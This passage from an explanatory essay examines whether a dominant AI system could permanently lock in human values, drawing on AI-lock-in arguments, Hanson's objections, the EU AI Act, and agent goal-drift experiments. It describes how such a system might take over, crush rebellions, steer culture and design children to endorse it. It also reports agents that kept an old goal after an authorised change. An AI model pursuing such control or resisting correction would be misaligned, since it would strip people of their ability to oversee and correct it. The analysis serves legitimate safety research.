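The European Union's AI Act more specifically bans AI systems that manipulate people's behaviour without their awareness and impair their ability to make informed choices, where significant harm is reasonably likely (Article 5(1)(a), as described in Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Playing with the Brain*). Lawmakers had narrowed the ban during drafting. According to the Open University of Catalonia (UOC, 2023), the late-2023 draft applied only if the technique caused significant harm and led someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made,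 and it exempted approved therapeutic uses. *Cognitive Freedom and Legal Accountability* argues that imprecise definitions and gaps still make it hard to hold anyone responsible under the Act.

The ban might cover a rigged survey that tricked residents into voting to clear a forest, if a court counted the loss as significant harm. It is a poor fit for the girl's upbringing, because her lessons weren't hidden, no single decision stands out, and she would deny that anyone had harmed her. A judge trying to work out what she would otherwise have decided would face the baseline problem again.

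AI developers also publish principles for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude instructs the model to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It treats influence the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which resembles the test of whether people would accept a process they understood. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, including through selective emphasis or omission. These rules are stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because they apply without proof of harm. But they mostly concern what a model does in conversation. A system could follow them in every conversation with residents and still change the city's values through the jobs, footpaths and school subjects it chooses.

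A takeover would also affect the laws and the principles differently. A law needs a court or regulator that can stop the offender, and by definition nobody can stop a dominant AI system. The system could leave the AI Act in force and decide every case itself. Developers' principles don't depend on outside enforcement, because training is supposed to build them into the system beforehand. That training might fail, as earlier safety training did in the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings. If the training succeeded, the principles could still restrain the system after every outside check was gone, but residents who found a gap in them would have to ask the system to close it.

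## Whether the changed values would last

In a thousand years, the girl who started school under the city's system could have forty generations of descendants. Whether they would still rate the loss of a living forest at 4 points depends on the stability of both the system's goals and the values it gave the residents.

The survival of the system wouldn't guarantee that the changed values survived, or vice versa. A system that only wanted to stay in power could do so for a thousand years while its residents took up forest worship and later abandoned it for something else. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson worries about a similar case. A very competent world government that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might stop any rival from rising while the residents' culture drifted in a way that slowly shrank the population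 to nothing. Values can also outlast whoever taught them, as racial hatred outlasted the Nazi state in a minority of the Germans who grew up under it.

### How a system could keep its goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. They say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

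Their argument starts with storage. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has created, because they didn't write down enough of their views. An institution could instead store a whole mind, such as an AI that had discussed hundreds of hard cases with the founders, and consult it whenever a new case came up. Computers can also keep data almost free of errors. Suppose each of *n* copies of a binary digit has a probability *p* of damage in a year, and the institution resets them all every year to whatever the majority shows. For an odd number of copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

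$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged, the chance that most of the copies are damaged is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. These figures hold only if damage to one copy doesn't make damage to another more likely, so the institution would have to keep the copies far apart.

The institution must also act on the stored goal. Human officials have aims of their own, but loyal AI systems could do all their work. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem, because it could use AI no smarter than people, test it for as long as it liked and ban competitors. A system with a mistaken goal could presumably preserve that goal in the same way.

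Even a loyal AI has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. The institution could take several precautions:

- For important decisions, it could restart an untouched copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift.
- It could give several copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their verdicts.
- It could have fresh copies supervise the experienced ones.
- If some argument kept causing trouble, it could avoid that argument, or even halt philosophy and technical progress altogether.

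In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares restarting the original AI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Finally, the institution has to survive. Its AI systems could put down rebellions, so the remaining threat is natural disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate that these have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or its civilisation. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But diseases don't infect computers, and asteroids and volcanoes kill mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, so an AI system with nuclear power could survive these disasters. It might, however, outlive the people whose values it had shaped.

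In "AGI and Lock-in", Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and survival solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could stop changing altogether.

### What used to bring regimes down

No state has lasted nearly that long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four reasons for this and argue that AI could remove them. But removing a threat to the system's rule wouldn't necessarily keep the residents' values the same.

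| Past source of change | Example | Would a dominant AI remove the threat to its rule? | Could residents' values still change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | Only if it ruled everywhere | Yes, if they could see how others lived |
| Ageing and death | A new leader has different views | Yes, because software doesn't age | Yes, though the system would teach each new generation |
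| New technology and ways of life | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Largely, because no invention would let a weak rival catch up | Yes, unless the system also stopped invention |
| Internal revolt | The army refuses to defend the regime | Yes, if its AI workers stayed loyal | Yes, because people can change their minds without rebelling |

Researchers disagree about how much the ageing of rulers matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Caplan also wrote on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state needs reliable successors, but to keep up with freer countries it has to expose them to outside influences that may weaken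 their faith in the system. An AI system that never dies would avoid this dilemma because it would need no successors.

MacAskill points out that death has always limited how long any set of values stays in power, and that medicine might remove this limit. But longer lives could also make it harder for the system to change everyone's values, because its opponents would live longer too. A man who was fifty at the takeover might still be alive at 500, telling people what the forest used to mean to him.

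A dominant AI system might also choose what children were like from birth. MacAskill expects that a future dictatorship could design most new beings, including AI systems and perhaps human children, to endorse it. It would then have little need to watch them. Designing children this way would shape their values far more directly than controlling information, and parents would have much less influence over those values.

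A regime wouldn't need all these powers at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. Whether this leads to permanent control depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government would have an 81% chance of never losing power.

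### What a singleton has no protection against

A bad singleton would face none of the outside resistance that a badly run country eventually meets. Bostrom lists several forms of this resistance: competitors overtake the country, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people emigrate, and foreign inventions find their way in. More successful societies also give its people an example to copy.

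The city is still exposed to all these pressures because it has neighbours. If the system ruled the whole world, even an unhappy resident might not suspect the system, because she would have nothing to compare it with.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep different societies and regional diversity within itself to reduce this danger. For example, the system could let one district run its own schools and another do without AI assistants. This would help only if people could move between districts and get honest information about how the others were doing. The system would also have to tolerate a district that made it look bad. That district would be the one most worth keeping, but a system that sought approval would have a reason to close it.

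Competition is also the hardest source of change for technology to remove, according to the writer Holden Karnofsky in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. Governments could still attack one another even if nobody aged and no ruler made mistakes. But competition might end if whoever first built very advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead. Under a dominant AI system, competition could return only if the system lost control.

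### Drift in systems that learn

Experiments with AI agents give some reason to doubt that a system would keep its goals. Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), gave agents a goal and pressured them to pursue a different one. All the agents tended to drift more from the original goal in long tasks that required them to adapt.

Newer AI models kept to an assigned goal better than older ones, but not always after taking over from a model that had drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise an investment fund's profits, while news and messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 rounds of trading, the newer models hardly drifted. The researchers then had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, trade for 30 rounds, during which it drifted from the goal. Newer models were shown its record and took over the trading, and several of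 them continued to drift. Among the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading experiments.

This result matters for the plan to restart an untouched copy of the original system. The newer models were also fresh, and they went astray because of the history they read. A restarted system would also need to know what had happened in the city, and a predecessor whose values had drifted might have written the account. Giving several copies different accounts could help, but only if someone reliable wrote them.

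A record can also lead a model to keep pursuing an old goal. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with an environmental one halfway through, and two of the models consistently kept pursuing profit. A system's own past might therefore lead it to stick to its old goal even after someone with the authority to change its instructions has done so.

Freezing a system wouldn't make it fully stable either. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes agents that get worse as their memories build up, partly because new memories interfere with old ones, even though their underlying models never change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models that kept training, using data they had generated themselves, gradually lost some of their initial safety behaviour.

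These agents had far less supervision and testing than a dominant institution could provide, so they show that drift is a real problem but not that it is unavoidable. Drift wouldn't necessarily help the residents either. If the system came to care about canals instead of trams, it might start teaching people to love canals, which would change their values again without restoring the original ones.

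### Hanson's case against lasting control

Hanson doubts that a system which never dies would keep the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but people keep changing it until it stops working well. Hanson also doubts that one AI would suddenly become far more capable than everyone else, which he thinks a permanent takeover would require.

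Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could reply that cities and companies have never been able to restart their founders. This reply is strong against the comparison with organisations but weaker against the comparison with software. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains that programmers adapt a large program to new needs piece by piece, until its parts depend on one another so much that every further change is difficult. Eventually they usually throw it away and write a new one. Hanson sees similar decay in legal systems, older companies and empires. Perfect copies of the original program don't prevent the decay, because the original no longer suits the world around it.

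Decay of this kind would make the system inflexible before causing it to collapse. The city's schools might go on teaching the same lessons for centuries because nobody, including the system, could safely change them. So Hanson's argument counts against permanent rule, but it allows for a long period in which values hardly change.

Hanson's argument about cultural drift is more of a threat to the residents' new values. He told The Jim Rutt Show that people who reach old age find that the world has changed even in what seem to be its deepest values. A ruler that ignores culture wouldn't stop this. Suppose the average weight that residents give the forest moves up or down by one point at random each generation. After 100 generations, it will typically have moved about 10 points. But if the system also closes a tenth of the gap between the average and its own target each generation, the typical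 distance from the target never exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

A gentle but persistent push could therefore contain drift indefinitely. Hanson himself says in *The End of Culture*, on Overcoming Bias, that deliberate steering is the most promising cure for drift. It would take much better knowledge of how cultures change, a more competent government, and people who valued their culture's ability to survive. A dominant AI system might well have the knowledge and competence. It could then steer the culture towards its own goals, even if that made the culture less likely to survive.

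Hanson also fears that central powers meant to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries debating its values before making irreversible choices. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long could freeze values itself. Both fear permanent central control, but they disagree about how likely it is and how to avoid it.

### Old values and new questions

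People can keep a value but no longer know how to apply it when circumstances change. Suppose the system taught everyone to respect hard work, and then machines took over all the jobs. People might decide to respect those who train for marathons, those who supervise machines, or nobody. Each would be a reasonable interpretation of the old value, but the resulting societies would be very different.

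The system could ask its stored mind for a ruling. It could check whether that mind had drifted by giving an earlier copy a fair summary of the ruling and seeing whether the copy objected. It could also check whether the ruling depended on the order of the arguments. If the answer remained unclear, a cautious system could forbid the machines. Refusing everything unfamiliar would keep old values easy to apply, but the city would lose most of what new technology could offer.

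More hopefully, people who think long enough may end up with similar values wherever they start. The girl's great-grandchildren might then reason their way to much the same view of forests as people who grew up without the system. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that if this is true, their claim fails for any institution that keeps doing philosophy, though it would still hold for one that refused to.

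In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse mostly reject the hope that people's values will converge. People today agree on the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement might disappear once everyone had plenty of both. People whose values are close now could also end up far apart if those values kept changing in different directions. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are happiest, and so about what kind of world to build.

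Moral progress is evidence for convergence, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that modern people naturally judge the past by modern values. The trend might also have come from industrial economies or the outcome of particular wars. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues, more optimistically, that moral change can have a direction without any moral facts to guide it, because institutions preserve improvements and build on them. In the city, the system would run those institutions and could decide which changes to preserve.

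Better advice might not be enough either. Very capable AI could find flaws in everyone's reasoning, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think many people would ignore conclusions that seemed alien to them. The girl would also need to hear objections to what the system taught her and want to follow them through, and if the system prevented either, convergence would be irrelevant for her.

### Getting older values back

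If the system's control ended, perhaps because it broke down or switched itself off, some changes would reverse quickly. People who had only pretended to agree could stop pretending, as East Germans did in 1989. People with false beliefs about ambulance response times could correct them by timing a few ambulances. People might also lose confidence they had gained only because the system kept repeating their own views.

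Changed core values would be slower to reverse. Even with West Germany next door as an example, East Germans' views on the role of the state moved only part of the way towards West German ones before stalling. The Mormon Church banned polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most Mormons now disapprove of it themselves.

Bisin and Verdier's model gives a rough idea of how long recovery could take. In the earlier example, the share of residents who cared about forests fell from a fifth to one in 64 over five generations in which children could learn this only at home. Suppose children can then learn from anyone again, and all parents care equally about passing on their values, with Δ*V* at 0.75. The share *q* then changes each generation to

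$$q' = q + 0.75\,q(1-q)(1-2q)$$

The share rises from 1.6% to 2.7%, then 4.5%, and passes 20% in the sixth generation, so recovery takes about as long as the decline did. In the worst case from the same example, where the system had convinced parents that most of the city agreed with them, only about 15 people in a million would still care. Recovery would then take about 18 generations, if so few people managed to pass the value on at all. If nobody still cared, the share would stay at zero unless someone discovered the value again.

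The most useful thing to preserve would therefore be a community that still lived by the old values, even a small one. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. A crusade between 1209 and 1229 killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. People can still read about Cathar beliefs, but no Cathar community remains to raise children in them.

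Records would still help, especially if someone kept them where the system couldn't edit them. The grandmother's diary could show her descendants that people once valued the forest at 20 points, and that their own view wasn't the only possible one. It would reveal little about what she would have thought of a forest of engineered trees. Stored minds could answer such questions, and the technology that would let a system preserve its own values could also preserve the values of people it had replaced. But a system trying to make its changes last would have little reason to use the technology that way.

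The values the system imposed might also fade without the old ones returning. *Can we influence the values of our descendants* discusses studies that looked for values passing down through many generations and found no strong effect. One suggested explanation is that religion and political leanings pass down better than personal values such as trust. If transmission is generally weak, the imposed values might disappear within a few centuries of the system's end, but so might anything the last people who loved forests had taught their children.

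Recovering a lost value could also depend on whether the thing people once valued still exists. A resident who had never cared about forests might begin to if she could walk in one every week. But if the city had cleared the forest while nobody minded, she would have only the diary, and a new forest would not grow within her lifetime.
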